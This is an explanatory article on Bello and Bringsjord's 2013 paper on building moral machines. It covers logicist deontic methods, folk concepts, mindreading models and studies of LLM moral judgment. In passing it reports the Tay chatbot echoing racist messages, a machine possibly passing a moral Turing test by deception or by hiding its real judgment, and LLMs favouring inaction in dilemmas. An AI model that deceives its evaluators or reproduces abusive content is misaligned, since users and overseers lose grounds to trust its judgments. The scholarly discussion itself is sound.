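# Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord's "On How to Build a Moral Machine" (2013)

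## What is the paper, and what was machine ethics like when it appeared?

*On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013) is a paper by Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord in machine ethics, the field concerned with building machines that take moral considerations into account when deciding what to do. It appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi* (volume 32, issue 2, pages 251–266). Bello is a cognitive scientist who had by then moved from the Air Force Research Laboratory to the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy. Bringsjord is a logician and philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

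In what they call a plea to their colleagues, Bello and Bringsjord argue that theories of how a machine should make moral judgments ought to fit the empirical data on how people make them. They start from the fact that philosophers have not agreed on whether free will exists, what a person is, or what it takes to be a moral agent (something that can do wrong) or a moral patient (something that can be wronged), although a machine that makes moral judgments would need all of these concepts. They tentatively propose studying the versions of these concepts that ordinary people use, and how those versions might depend on the way the human mind works. They then take one case, people's intuitions about the self and about being the cause of an outcome, and use a computer model to try to explain part of the variation in what people say about it.

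Seven years before this paper, Bello and Bringsjord defended a programme that looked very different. It called for a robot that does only what it can prove an ethical code permits, and it made no use of psychology.

### Machine ethics from 2005 to 2012

The field was small and new. In autumn 2005 AAAI (2005), the American society for AI research, held a symposium on it, with nineteen papers on topics including a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, Asimov's laws and a proposal to derive ethics from statistics. The next summer Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made the case for machine ethics to engineers in *Why Machine Ethics?* Driverless trains already ran at airports and on some metro lines, and the three asked whether we would want the computer on a runaway train to use the information if it detected five workers on one track and a child on the other. They also described how Colin Allen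 drove from Texas to California without using his credit card on the way, then tried to buy fuel with it and found that the card company's computer had flagged the account. A person on the telephone listened to his explanation and removed the flag. Little was at stake in that case, but an automated medical system could refuse an operation in the same way.

Allen and colleagues wanted ethics inside the machine because engineers often cannot predict what a complex system will do in a new situation. Wendell Wallach repeated the point for a general audience in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, writing that designers can anticipate every situation only for simple applications. Allen and colleagues thought engineers could postpone the question of whether such a machine would really be a moral agent. In the working sense, an artificial moral agent is just a machine designed to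 make or act on moral judgments.

*Artificial morality* (2005), by the same three authors, sorted the ways to build a moral machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer picks a moral theory and writes it into software. Thomas Powers's *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) is a clear example. Powers took Kant's test of whether one could will the principle behind an action as a universal law, interpreted it as a consistency check, and suggested that a machine could use it to classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Allen and colleagues worried that the moral principles used in top-down designs often recommend incompatible actions, or none. They also worried that some principles require computations that no machine can finish, because the consequences of an action have no natural end.

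A bottom-up designer has the machine learn. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built a well-known system that decides whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again. They chose three duties beforehand (avoid harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy), so the system was not purely bottom-up. They scored each option from −2 to +2 on each duty, gave the program four cases on which ethicists agreed, and let it search for a rule. The rule it found was to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. That rule gave the ethicists' answer in the other fourteen cases, a neat result in a very narrow domain. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, later objected that such a system must cope with conflicting intuitions. Designers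 could also imitate how children acquire morality, but Allen and colleagues pointed out that this process is not very reliable even with children.

Most people who thought about it at length ended up wanting a hybrid. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that moral agency mixes both kinds of process, often at different speeds. We ask a few questions before acting, then review the episode afterwards to do better next time. Allen added that we were "a long way" from building anything so sophisticated.

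### The logicist approach

Bello and Bringsjord took a top-down approach but, unusually, declined to pick the ethical theory. At the 2005 symposium, Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello presented *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, in which they encoded a logic of obligation in Athena, a computer system for writing and checking proofs. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) turned this into a general method in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. The work expressed both alarm and confidence. Bringsjord (2006) wrote on a slide in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, "If these robots behave immorally, we are killed, or worse." In the version of the methodology paper that appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Bringsjord and colleagues called themselves optimists, in opposition to the computer scientist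 Bill Joy, who had argued that powerful and immoral robots were coming.

A deontic logic is a formal logic with extra symbols for moral notions such as obligation and permission. The standard one adds to ordinary logic one operator, ○, and two axioms that govern it. The formula ○P means that P ought to be the case.

- ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P implies Q, then, if P ought to be, so ought Q.
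- ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be, its opposite is not something that ought to be.

There is also a rule that whatever the logic can prove without assumptions ought to be the case, and this covers only logical truths. An action is permissible when there is no obligation to refrain from it.

This logic is poorly suited to robotics because it does not represent agents. "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" does not specify who must bring it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "agent *a* sees to it that P" and another for "agent *a* ought to see to it that P". The logician Murakami had supplied axioms for it and shown that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a formula is a theorem.

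In this method, human overseers choose an ethical code, which can be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a blend (utilitarian for doses of painkiller, say, and duty-based for mercy killing). Logicians translate the code into formulas, then add others for general truths about time, events and actions, and for details of the particular workplace, including the hospital's floor plan. Every meaningful action the robot takes must be proved at least permissible from all these formulas. If the automated provers don't produce an answer, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work the question out, using software that lets them reason about the logic from outside.

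In return, the overseers are guaranteed that the robots take only permissible actions, and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, apart from ties and conflicts. Bringsjord and colleagues thought this far better than testing, because a robot can pass every test and still fail later, whereas a proof that it will behave rules that failure out. The proof does so only if its premises are true. They also insisted on proofs that resemble the way mathematicians argue, by supposing something and seeing what follows, so that overseers could read the robot's justification.

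### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Their worked example takes place in a hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but extreme pain and needs very expensive medication. Each robot could do something bad. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay H2's medication to save money because the hospital is short of it.

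Bringsjord and colleagues then wrote four rival codes and ranked the four possible outcomes. In the best outcome (+!!), H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the medication. Delaying the medication alone is bad (−), ending life support alone is worse (−!), and doing both is worst (−!!). They used these marks instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that outcomes must be measured in utilities. They used the prover to check whether the best outcome follows from each code.

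| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end H1's life support | No |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 ought to delay H2's medication | No |
| O | R2 ought not to delay H2's medication | No |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 ought not to end H1's life support | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the medication, and it adds that R1 ought not to end the life support. If both robots do as they ought, both patients get their care, which is the outcome ranked best. J and J* fail for the obvious reason. O's failure is more instructive because nothing in O is wicked. O has no rule for R1, so no one can prove that R1 will leave the life support alone, and because the method relies on proof, that gap counts as a failure.

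The result depends mostly on two premises that don't come from the logic. The first is that the robots do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues get this by assuming that the obligations are "stringent", meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. The codes in the table state only plain obligations, so one must also assume that these are stringent, and the paper leaves that step to human oversight and an interactive proof system. The second premise is the ranking of outcomes, which people wrote. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the search for the best outcome as selecting O* over its rivals, but an administrator who put organs and savings at the top would get J* from the same machinery, with equally valid proofs.

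Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged three difficulties with their own approach. The most interesting is a paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It consists of four statements that could all be true in any hospital: Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation; it ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he is going to; if Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to; and Jones does not operate. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, the last two imply that he ought not to, and the second axiom above forbids having both. So the logic breaks down when a human colleague has failed in a duty, which is a time when one would want the robot to reason reliably. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to mechanise them. Speed troubled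 them less, because they expected a robot's whole theory to contain no more than four million formulas, which provers could already manage.

Their last difficulty was that the method is not fully general. It cannot be applied where people cannot formulate an ethical code, and the authors recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations of that kind.

### What someone has to supply

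Besides a code, the method needs outside input on how to apply the code's terms. Under Asimov's First Law, for example, a robot may not harm a human being. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for it: for any robot x, any human y and any state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not come about. A prover can handle "for any" and "ought", but the logic doesn't determine what counts as *human* or *injurious*. Someone has to decide whether a painful injection is injurious, and whether a patient whose brain has stopped working is still a human being in the relevant sense. Then something in the robot has to recognise the cases. Gordon Briggs raised this second problem in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, arguing that if perception gives the ethical reasoner a wrong description of the situation, the robot may act wrongly however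 good its reasoning is.

In their 2013 paper, Bello and Bringsjord single out the words "person", "free will" and "moral agent", which are troublesome in the same way. They base their response on three ideas from psychology and philosophy.

A *folk concept* is an idea as ordinary people use it, whether or not it is philosophically sound. A parent who tells a child "you didn't have to hit your sister" is using a folk concept of free will. The remark makes sense even though the parent has no view on whether the laws of physics leave room for choice.

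*Mindreading*, also called theory of mind, means working out what someone else believes, wants or intends. If you see a neighbour patting her pockets at her front door, you know that she wants to get in and thinks she has her keys. Moral judgment regularly depends on this ability. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because somebody swapped the labels has done something quite different from a nurse who knew it was the wrong drug. Psychologists test mindreading with the false-belief task, in which a child predicts where a person will look for an object that someone moved while that person was out of the room. The logicists Arkoudas and Bringsjord published a formal treatment of the task in 2008, which *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* lists among the uses of a later, richer logic from the same line of work.

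A *cognitive architecture* is a theory, usually in the form of a running program, of the fixed mechanisms that underlie all of a mind's thinking. For example, most people find it hard to do a long sum while following a conversation, or to park in a tight space while talking on the telephone. An architecture explains both difficulties by a single limit on attention, which must then hold for every other task the program models, including moral judgment. Bello's interest in such programs was professional as well as philosophical, since an ONR research description, *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, names him as its contact and lists among its topics how an architecture should represent mental states.

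## Why should a moral machine be constrained by how people judge?

Bello and Bringsjord's argument in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* is short enough to set out in five steps.

1. A machine that makes moral judgments needs the concepts of free will, personhood, moral agency and moral patienthood.
2. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these, and no agreement is in sight.
3. So there is little hope of a machine that always does the right thing by some general ethic and also explains itself in a way that a human partner can understand.
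4. A tentative way forward is to study the folk concepts behind people's moral intuitions, and how those concepts might depend on human cognitive architecture.
5. That study should use computer models of the human mind in place of the rational-actor models that much of philosophical ethics assumes.

A newborn can be wronged, so it is a moral patient, though not yet a moral agent. People disagree about whether embryos and fish are moral patients. A rational-actor model treats a decision-maker as having consistent preferences and always picking the action with the best expected result. In the usual version, that is the action *a* with the largest sum of p(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes *o*, where p is the probability of the outcome given the action and u is its value. People don't calculate this sum at a hospital bedside. The model leaves out limited attention, patchy memory and the difficulty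 of guessing what other people think, which cognitive architectures are meant to describe.

### Do the steps hold?

The Andersons' program for patients who refuse treatment uses only three duties and a table of scores, but it still relies on one of these concepts. Its rule depends on whether the refusal is "fully autonomous", and a person had to decide that before the program could start. A machine that filled in its own scores would need some idea of free choice.

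Philosophers' disagreements matter less in practice than one might expect. People with opposite views on free will agree that a sleepwalker is not to blame for breaking a vase. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues each reply to critics of machine ethics, and several make a similar point. Alejandro Rosas argues that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimal consensus for machines to share. Susan and Michael Anderson would keep autonomous machines out of any domain where people don't agree on correct behaviour. That policy is sensible, but it doesn't solve Bello and Bringsjord's problem in those domains.

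The argument depends mostly on the third step, where the words "by some general ethic" matter. If designers pick an ethic and stipulate a definition of "person", a logicist robot, which acts only when it can prove that the action is permissible, could in principle always do right by that ethic, whatever philosophers think of those choices. It could even print the proof. But if the definition requires the ability to make plans, the robot would treat an adult's sprained wrist before a newborn's failing heart and explain, correctly under that definition, that the newborn is not a person. A nurse could follow every line of this explanation and still not understand how anyone could think it. If the robot's explanations didn't have to be intelligible, the philosophers' disagreement would make choosing a definition awkward, but it would give designers no particular reason to consult psychology.

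Some writers ask for more than intelligibility. Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, argues that machines making tough moral choices must produce justifications that people find psychologically compelling and acceptable. This is a little worrying, since a justification can be compelling without describing how the machine decided. Dorobantu and Wilks, in *Moral Orthoses*, observe that current learning algorithms are ethically inscrutable in much the same way that people are, so perhaps we already accept less explanation from each other than we ask of machines.

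The argument also has a gap, because a machine could reach its judgment in one vocabulary and explain it in another, as a radiologist does when she tells a patient what a scan shows. To do this, the machine would need a good model of how people think about persons and blame, but it would not have to think that way itself. The demand for explanation is therefore a strong reason to study folk concepts, but a weaker reason to build machines that judge by them.

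Disagreement among philosophers is not a reason to prefer folk concepts, because ordinary people disagree too. Bello and Bringsjord's own case study concerns variation in what people say about the self and causal responsibility. The advantage of folk concepts is that the machine's human partner already uses them, so this step also depends on the demand for explanation. Another difficulty is that people's moral judgments may partly influence their judgments about intention and free will, as well as the reverse, according to research reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*. If people decide that a man acted freely partly because they already think he did wrong, a machine can't simply take the folk concept of free will as an input to its moral judgment. This is a reason to study the mental process that produces folk concepts rather than copy the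 concepts from a questionnaire.

It is also unclear whether the machine should be constrained by how people judge each other or by what they expect of machines, since the two may differ. Scheutz and Malle have studied what ordinary people expect of autonomous systems when someone will die whatever the system does.

Not everyone wants to replace rational-actor models with psychology. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that our moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, so engineers should tackle that problem directly and take only the relevant lessons from psychology. His solution draws on John Rawls and leads to the maximin principle, which favours the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This design is much simpler than a simulated mind, but the robot still needs a way to determine whose worst outcome counts, which is again the question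 of moral patienthood.

### One rule and a tower of soda cans

Gordon Briggs gives a reason to care about psychology that does not depend on explanation. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, he imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is that it is wrong to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator wants it to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. The robot refuses the direct order, but when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it knocks the tower down, because nobody has taught it that driving forward would do that.

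Briggs fixes that, but the operator then tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot believes this. Briggs makes the robot trust its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has just given the tower away, and the robot knocks it down again. Finally, Briggs has the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after giving an unethical order. This stops the deception but makes the robot useless to honest people, because a user who gave the order after forgetting which tower was which can't explain the mistake to a robot that no longer believes them.

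To tell the cheat from the muddled user, the robot must work out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will destroy the tower and wants it done anyway. Applying even this very simple rule therefore requires mindreading. This is only a thought experiment, and it supports less than Bello and Bringsjord propose, because a robot that models what people believe and intend could still use some other concept of a person. But it shows that a robot may need mindreading to act rightly, even if it never has to explain itself.

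### Objections to copying human judgment

The obvious objection is that facts about how people judge do not settle what is right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, raise it against machines that learn values from human behaviour. Some people behave in racist ways, but it does not follow that anyone ought to. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. Microsoft shut Tay down after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it answered in kind. The inference would be valid if we added the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, but Kim and colleagues ask what could justify that premise. Bryson, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, applies a similar thought to moral agency and patienthood, two concepts that Bello and Bringsjord use. Bryson argues that whether AI should have either is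 a matter for normative reasoning rather than discovery, because societies are constantly constructing their ethical systems.

The best reply is that Bello and Bringsjord ask only for constraints on theories, not for a survey to determine the right answer. Similarly, people have to be able to fill in a tax form, but that doesn't settle what the tax rates should be. This reply seems correct for mindreading. It works less well for "person", because a designer who adopts the folk concept has already decided who can be wronged.

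Kim and colleagues divide the work differently. In their scheme, an ethical principle implies a "test proposition" for each plan of action, and the machine uses data to find out whether the proposition is true. For a plan to lie on a loan application, the proposition might be that such lies would still work if every applicant told them, which a machine could check by learning about lenders. Facts about people therefore matter a great deal, but they can't establish the principles, which have to come from ethical theory. Someone must defend those principles, and Bello and Bringsjord doubt that philosophers will agree on the concepts needed to apply them.

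Human judgment is also biased, and a faithful model would copy the bias. Kim and colleagues list favouritism towards one's own group, self-serving bias and unconscious failure to notice wrongdoing. They also cite research finding that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone's, so asking experts does not help much. This is awkward for the Andersons, who derive their principles from ethicists' judgments about clear cases. In their reply to the critics, they agree that humans are far from ideal ethical reasoners and hope to build machines that do better.

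A model of how people reach their judgments can be more useful than a copy of the judgments. If people blame a stranger more than a cousin for the same act, a model that includes social closeness can show where the difference comes from, and a designer can remove it. The model can't be used to determine whether the designer should remove it, which is a moral question.

Matching people's moral judgments is poor evidence that a machine judges well. In a moral Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. A machine could pass by deception, or with bad reasoning that sounds human, and one capable of better judgment than ours might have to hide it to pass. For a machine in use, it would be safer to check that its reasoning can be inspected and reliably leads to its actions. Bello and Bringsjord, however, want a model to match people's answers in order to explain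 why those answers vary, and a model that matched them by trickery would be a bad explanation. The objection does apply to anyone who treats a good fit to human data as proof that a machine will behave well.

Critics also doubt that such machines teach us much about ourselves. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally, so putting those theories into a computer will not help us understand human morality. They cite experiments on emotion and on the influence of irrelevant features of the situation. This is an odd objection to Bello and Bringsjord, since it is close to their own starting point. But it does set them a high standard, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins think a machine would need all these factors together to emulate human morality perfectly. Bello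 and Bringsjord's hypothesis about their case study appeals to mindreading and the organisation of concepts, but not to emotion.

Alan Winfield, another machine ethicist who replied to the critics, defends starting with simple experiments. After building a minimally ethical robot with colleagues and testing it on a balanced dilemma, Winfield now thinks it is a fallacy that robots can resolve dilemmas better than people. Winfield concedes that these very simple experiments are far from explaining human morality.

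### Computational ethics

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues proposed a way to combine data on judgment with moral theory. The twenty authors include both Andersons and Tae Wan Kim, who are among those who most distrust human judgment. The proposal was inspired by David Marr's work on vision, which helped both psychologists and engineers by describing seeing as an algorithm.

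Bello and Bringsjord's method is a version of reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as logic, mathematics or code, and measure the judgments in representative samples of experts and the public. When a principle and a judgment conflict over a test case, the researchers must revise one of them.

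Awad and colleagues illustrate this with the allocation of donated kidneys. Suppose an algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health, which sounds reasonable. Researchers then find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, and they revise it. The public's views can also be corrected. Most people don't know how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, and telling them might bring their views closer to the experts'.

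Some conflicts will remain even when people have more information. A German commission on self-driving cars prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, while surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest programming machines with what the public would believe without ignorance, inattention, confusion or bias. To decide who should receive a kidney, for example, researchers can ask people which features of a patient should matter at all, have them choose between pairs of patients to estimate how much each feature counts, and then correct the result using experiments on what unbiased participants would choose.

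Reflective equilibrium answers the is–ought objection better than Bello and Bringsjord's plea alone, because it lets moral principles override the survey data. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and if the public's preference for the young is one, the survey will not reveal that. When principles and judgments conflict, reflective equilibrium requires revising something but does not determine what.

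### What language models change

When Bello and Bringsjord wrote, no machine could discuss blame and personhood fluently. Language models trained on human writing now can. Zhu and Lazar (2026) say in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that, until recently, researchers widely believed moral understanding in machines would require hand-programmed theory, values learned from people's choices or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Instead, training on internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, was enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning. The models learned to use folk concepts without anyone first explaining how the human mind produces them.

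Large language models' moral judgments differ somewhat from people's, however. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared a range of models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning that they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting.

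A second study, with 490 participants, found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. For example, a model with this bias might say no both when asked whether a doctor should keep a patient on a ventilator and when asked whether the doctor should switch it off. The people Cheung and colleagues tested did not show this bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models sensitive to an even more trivial change, from the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments do not hold.

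These studies look at verdicts, whereas Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, graded the reasoning. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks which criteria a response meets. To test whether the grading favoured one conclusion, they had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite sides of 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). Models' performance in mathematics and coding did not predict how well they reasoned about morals, and their reasoning favoured certain theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. The criteria reflect what philosophers think good reasoning contains, so a high score would not show that a model reasons as ordinary people do.

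Zhu and Lazar thought models scored poorly largely because of the task. The philosophers were listing everything that mattered, while the models were answering a question. So Zhu and Lazar had models write lists of criteria too. On 100 of the cases, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84 to 89% of the content of the philosophers' criteria, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. This is good evidence that the models know which considerations bear on a case. But four much smaller models captured 81 to 86% with their lists, although their ordinary answers scored below 60. Since much smaller models nearly matched the best ones, the test probably measures how easy it is to list considerations, and weighing them is the harder part of moral judgment.

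None of this shows that a model reaches its answers the way people do. A person and a model may both refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five others. If the person refuses because pushing feels like killing, and the model because "no" is the more likely word, their answers will differ when someone rewords the question. Cheung and colleagues' second study found such a divergence. Sharing a human quirk doesn't show that a model reasons as people do either. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old GPT-3.5 models, like people, accepted a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal, as in diverting a trolley, but they could have picked this up from their training text.

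The difference in process may not matter much for a dilemma that resembles thousands in the training text. Awad and colleagues expect it to matter in new situations, where there are no closely similar human judgments to match. They describe one process people seem to use when no rule fits, in which they estimate how many others would want to do the same thing, work out what would happen if they all did, and judge the act by the result. A machine that followed this procedure would have some basis for judging an unfamiliar case.

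The process also matters for explanation. Bello and Bringsjord wanted explanations that a human partner could understand. Language models produce such explanations easily, possibly even for two contradictory claims. People's accounts of their own decisions are also only sometimes accurate, as Awad and colleagues point out, which is why psychologists test them with controlled experiments. Some researchers now run similar experiments on machines to see whether the reasons a machine gives are connected to its decisions.

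## How does the paper's computer model explain judgments about who caused what?

Bello and Bringsjord's case study is about causing something, which is simpler than being to blame for it. The abstract of *On How to Build a Moral Machine* doesn't name the experiments behind the case study. They were probably the ones Knobe and Nichols reported in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self* (2011), because those also concern the self and causal responsibility.

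### John, the glass and the bee

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols wanted to know why a complete scientific account of the mind seems to many people to leave no room for free will. They suspected that the answer depends on what people count as the self. On a bodily conception, the self is everything inside the skin. On a psychological conception, it consists of memories, desires and other mental states. On an executive conception, it is something separate that considers these states and decides what to do. On this last conception, if John longs to be a famous guitarist but has stage fright, both the longing and the fright are part of the situation he has to deal with. Knobe and Nichols think that ordinary people use all three conceptions and move between them.

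In their first two studies, they looked for evidence of the executive self. Thirty people in a New York park read that John's eye blinked rapidly, then rated the statement "John caused his eye to blink" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The mean rating was 5.5 when John wanted to signal to a friend and 2.6 when he was startled and upset. Next, 41 philosophy students read that John's hand trembled because he thought about asking his boss for a promotion. They agreed that John's thoughts caused the trembling (5.8) but agreed much less that John caused it (3.76). If people took John to be the sum of his mental states, the two ratings should have been similar.

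In the third study, John has a nerve disease in his arm. A spasm makes his arm twitch, his hand pushes a glass off the table, and the glass hits the floor with a crash. Forty people rated either a statement about the twitch or one about the noise. In the fourth study, a bee lands next to John, who is afraid of bees, and his hand either withdraws (presumably by choice) or trembles. In some versions the movement also spills a glass of milk. The participants were 41 students.

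| What moved John's arm or hand | Statement | Mean agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Spasm | John caused his arm to twitch | 2.0 |
| Spasm | John caused the loud noise | 4.8 |
| He withdrew it from the bee | John caused his hand to move | 6.10 |
| It trembled with fear | John caused his hand to move | 3.95 |
| He withdrew it from the bee | John caused the milk to spill | 4.95 |
| It trembled with fear | John caused the milk to spill | 5.48 |

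The spasm result is strange because people tended to say that John caused the noise but not the twitch, even though the twitch caused the noise. In the bee study, whether John chose the movement made a large difference to people's answers about his hand, but not to their answers about the milk (interaction F(1, 39) = 14.9, p < .001).

Knobe and Nichols explain both results by "zooming". Someone looking out over a city can easily say that certain buildings are part of Microsoft, but someone studying the bricks and mortar of one building may find it bizarre that a physical object could be part of a corporation. Similarly, when people are asked about John's arm, they look closely at one movement and adopt the executive conception, in which his nerves and fears are not part of him. When they are asked about the noise, they consider the whole room and count his nerves as part of him.

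Two of the means fit this explanation less well. The rating for the trembling hand, 3.95, is almost at the midpoint of the scale, so the students were undecided about whether John caused the movement. When John chose to withdraw his hand, agreement that he caused the milk to spill was more than a point lower than agreement that he caused his hand to move, although the choice was his however much of the situation one considers. Perhaps the students noticed that John meant to move his hand but not to spill the milk.

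### A simpler explanation

Cossara (2012), in *Cognitive Science, Moral Responsibility and the Self*, replies that our use of the word "cause" changes while the self stays the same. We say that people cause movements of their own bodies only when the movements are voluntary, which is why it sounds odd to say that someone causes her heartbeat. We don't require this for events outside the body, so "I accidentally caused the glass to fall" is ordinary English.

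Cossara's rule gives the same answers as the shifting self for all six rows of the table. The studies can't separate the two explanations because every close-up question was about John's body and every wide one was about something outside it. A better test would be to describe a whole crowded restaurant and then ask people whether John caused his arm to twitch. Agreement should rise if zooming matters and stay low if Cossara is right.

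Knobe and Nichols had considered that people's concept of causation might be the complicated part, but they knew of no alternative that explained the full pattern. Cossara's rule explains it for these four studies. It does less well with a fifth, in which 43 students read about John and about a computer called VQ5T with a robotic hand. Each could stop electric shocks to a rat by moving a hand to the right. All of the computer's software was against the movement, and so were all of John's desires and thoughts, conscious and unconscious. The students tended to deny that the computer could still cause its hand to move (2.48) and to accept that John could (4.85). Both questions were about a bodily movement, so a rule that separates the body from the outside world doesn't explain the difference. An executive self that can ignore all of John's desires and thoughts does explain it. But this study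 didn't involve zooming, so the evidence that people believe in an executive self is better than the evidence that their idea of the self shifts.

### How the program reads a mind

The 2013 model extends a program built to explain how children learn mindreading, which Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis presented in *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007). It runs on Polyscheme, Nicholas Cassimatis's cognitive architecture, which consists of modules called "specialists". Each specialist handles one kind of reasoning, such as time, space, identity or rules, and has its own data structures. The specialists all work on the same proposition at once, and the program combines their assessments of whether it is true. Cassimatis and colleagues justify this shared focus of attention partly by the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour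 of the ink when the word spells a different colour. This suggests that reading and colour recognition run at the same time and interfere.

A proposition in Polyscheme has the form P(x₀, …, xₙ, t, w), where P is a relation between the objects x₀ to xₙ, t is a time and w is a world. R stands for the real world and E for all of time. Each proposition has two values, one for the evidence in its favour and one for the evidence against it, on a scale of certain, very likely, likely, maybe and unknown. For example, Likes(John, Mary, t, R) might start with "maybe" for both values. If someone then finds a note in which John declares his affection, the values become "certain" in favour and "unknown" against.

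The program's task is a version of the false-belief test. Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside. While she is out, the cookie moves to jar B. Where does Sue think it is? In such tests, three-year-olds typically answer with the new location and four-year-olds with the old one. The program goes through five steps.

1. It recognises Sue as an agent and creates an imagined world w in which Same(self, Sue, E, w) is true. In w, the program is Sue.
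2. It fills w with its own beliefs about the real world, slightly weakened, so that "certain" becomes "very likely". This leaves room for Sue to differ from the program without an immediate contradiction.
3. It sees the cookie in jar A at time 1. Because it is Sue in w, Sue sees the cookie there too. A rule that objects usually stay where they are puts the cookie in jar A at time 2 as well.
4. Sue goes outside and the program sees the cookie move to jar B. This belief also enters w. The proposition about the cookie's location has no label for who believes it, so the program concludes that the cookie is in jar B for Sue too, which is the three-year-old's mistake.
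5. A specialist notices that the program's line of sight differs from Sue's, although the two are supposed to be the same person. It moves the focus of attention to Sue's line of sight. She last saw the cookie in jar A, and the rule about objects staying put gives jar A as the answer.

According to Bello and colleagues, three-year-olds know everything they need for this task but haven't learned to attend to the other person's line of sight. The program learns to do so from failed predictions about people. It associates each failure with the propositions that were true at the time, and it comes to treat line of sight as a sign that a prediction may fail. Because the program imagines being Sue, it doesn't have to store a separate statement for everything she believes.

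This explanation is simple, but the children's answers are only weak evidence for it. Bello and Cassimatis had already explained the same change differently in *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition* (2006). Their model of a three-year-old had no way to connect an imagined world with another person's mind, whereas the 2007 model gives children of both ages that ability. If both programs can reproduce the change, we can't use it to tell which of them resembles a child.

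In *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind*, Hiatt and Trafton of the Naval Research Laboratory presented a rival model built in a different architecture, ACT-R. Their program first retrieves the object's real location, because that memory is the most active. It then works out that the absent person can't know this and picks the most salient location she did know about, without imagining being her. Hiatt and Trafton use simulation only for a harder task, in which a kitten crawls from one box to another and Sally, who missed this, wants to put a piece of fish under the box without the kitten. Only four of 16 children, aged about four and three-quarters, could say where she would try to put it. In the 2007 model, by contrast, even three-year-olds imagine being the other person.

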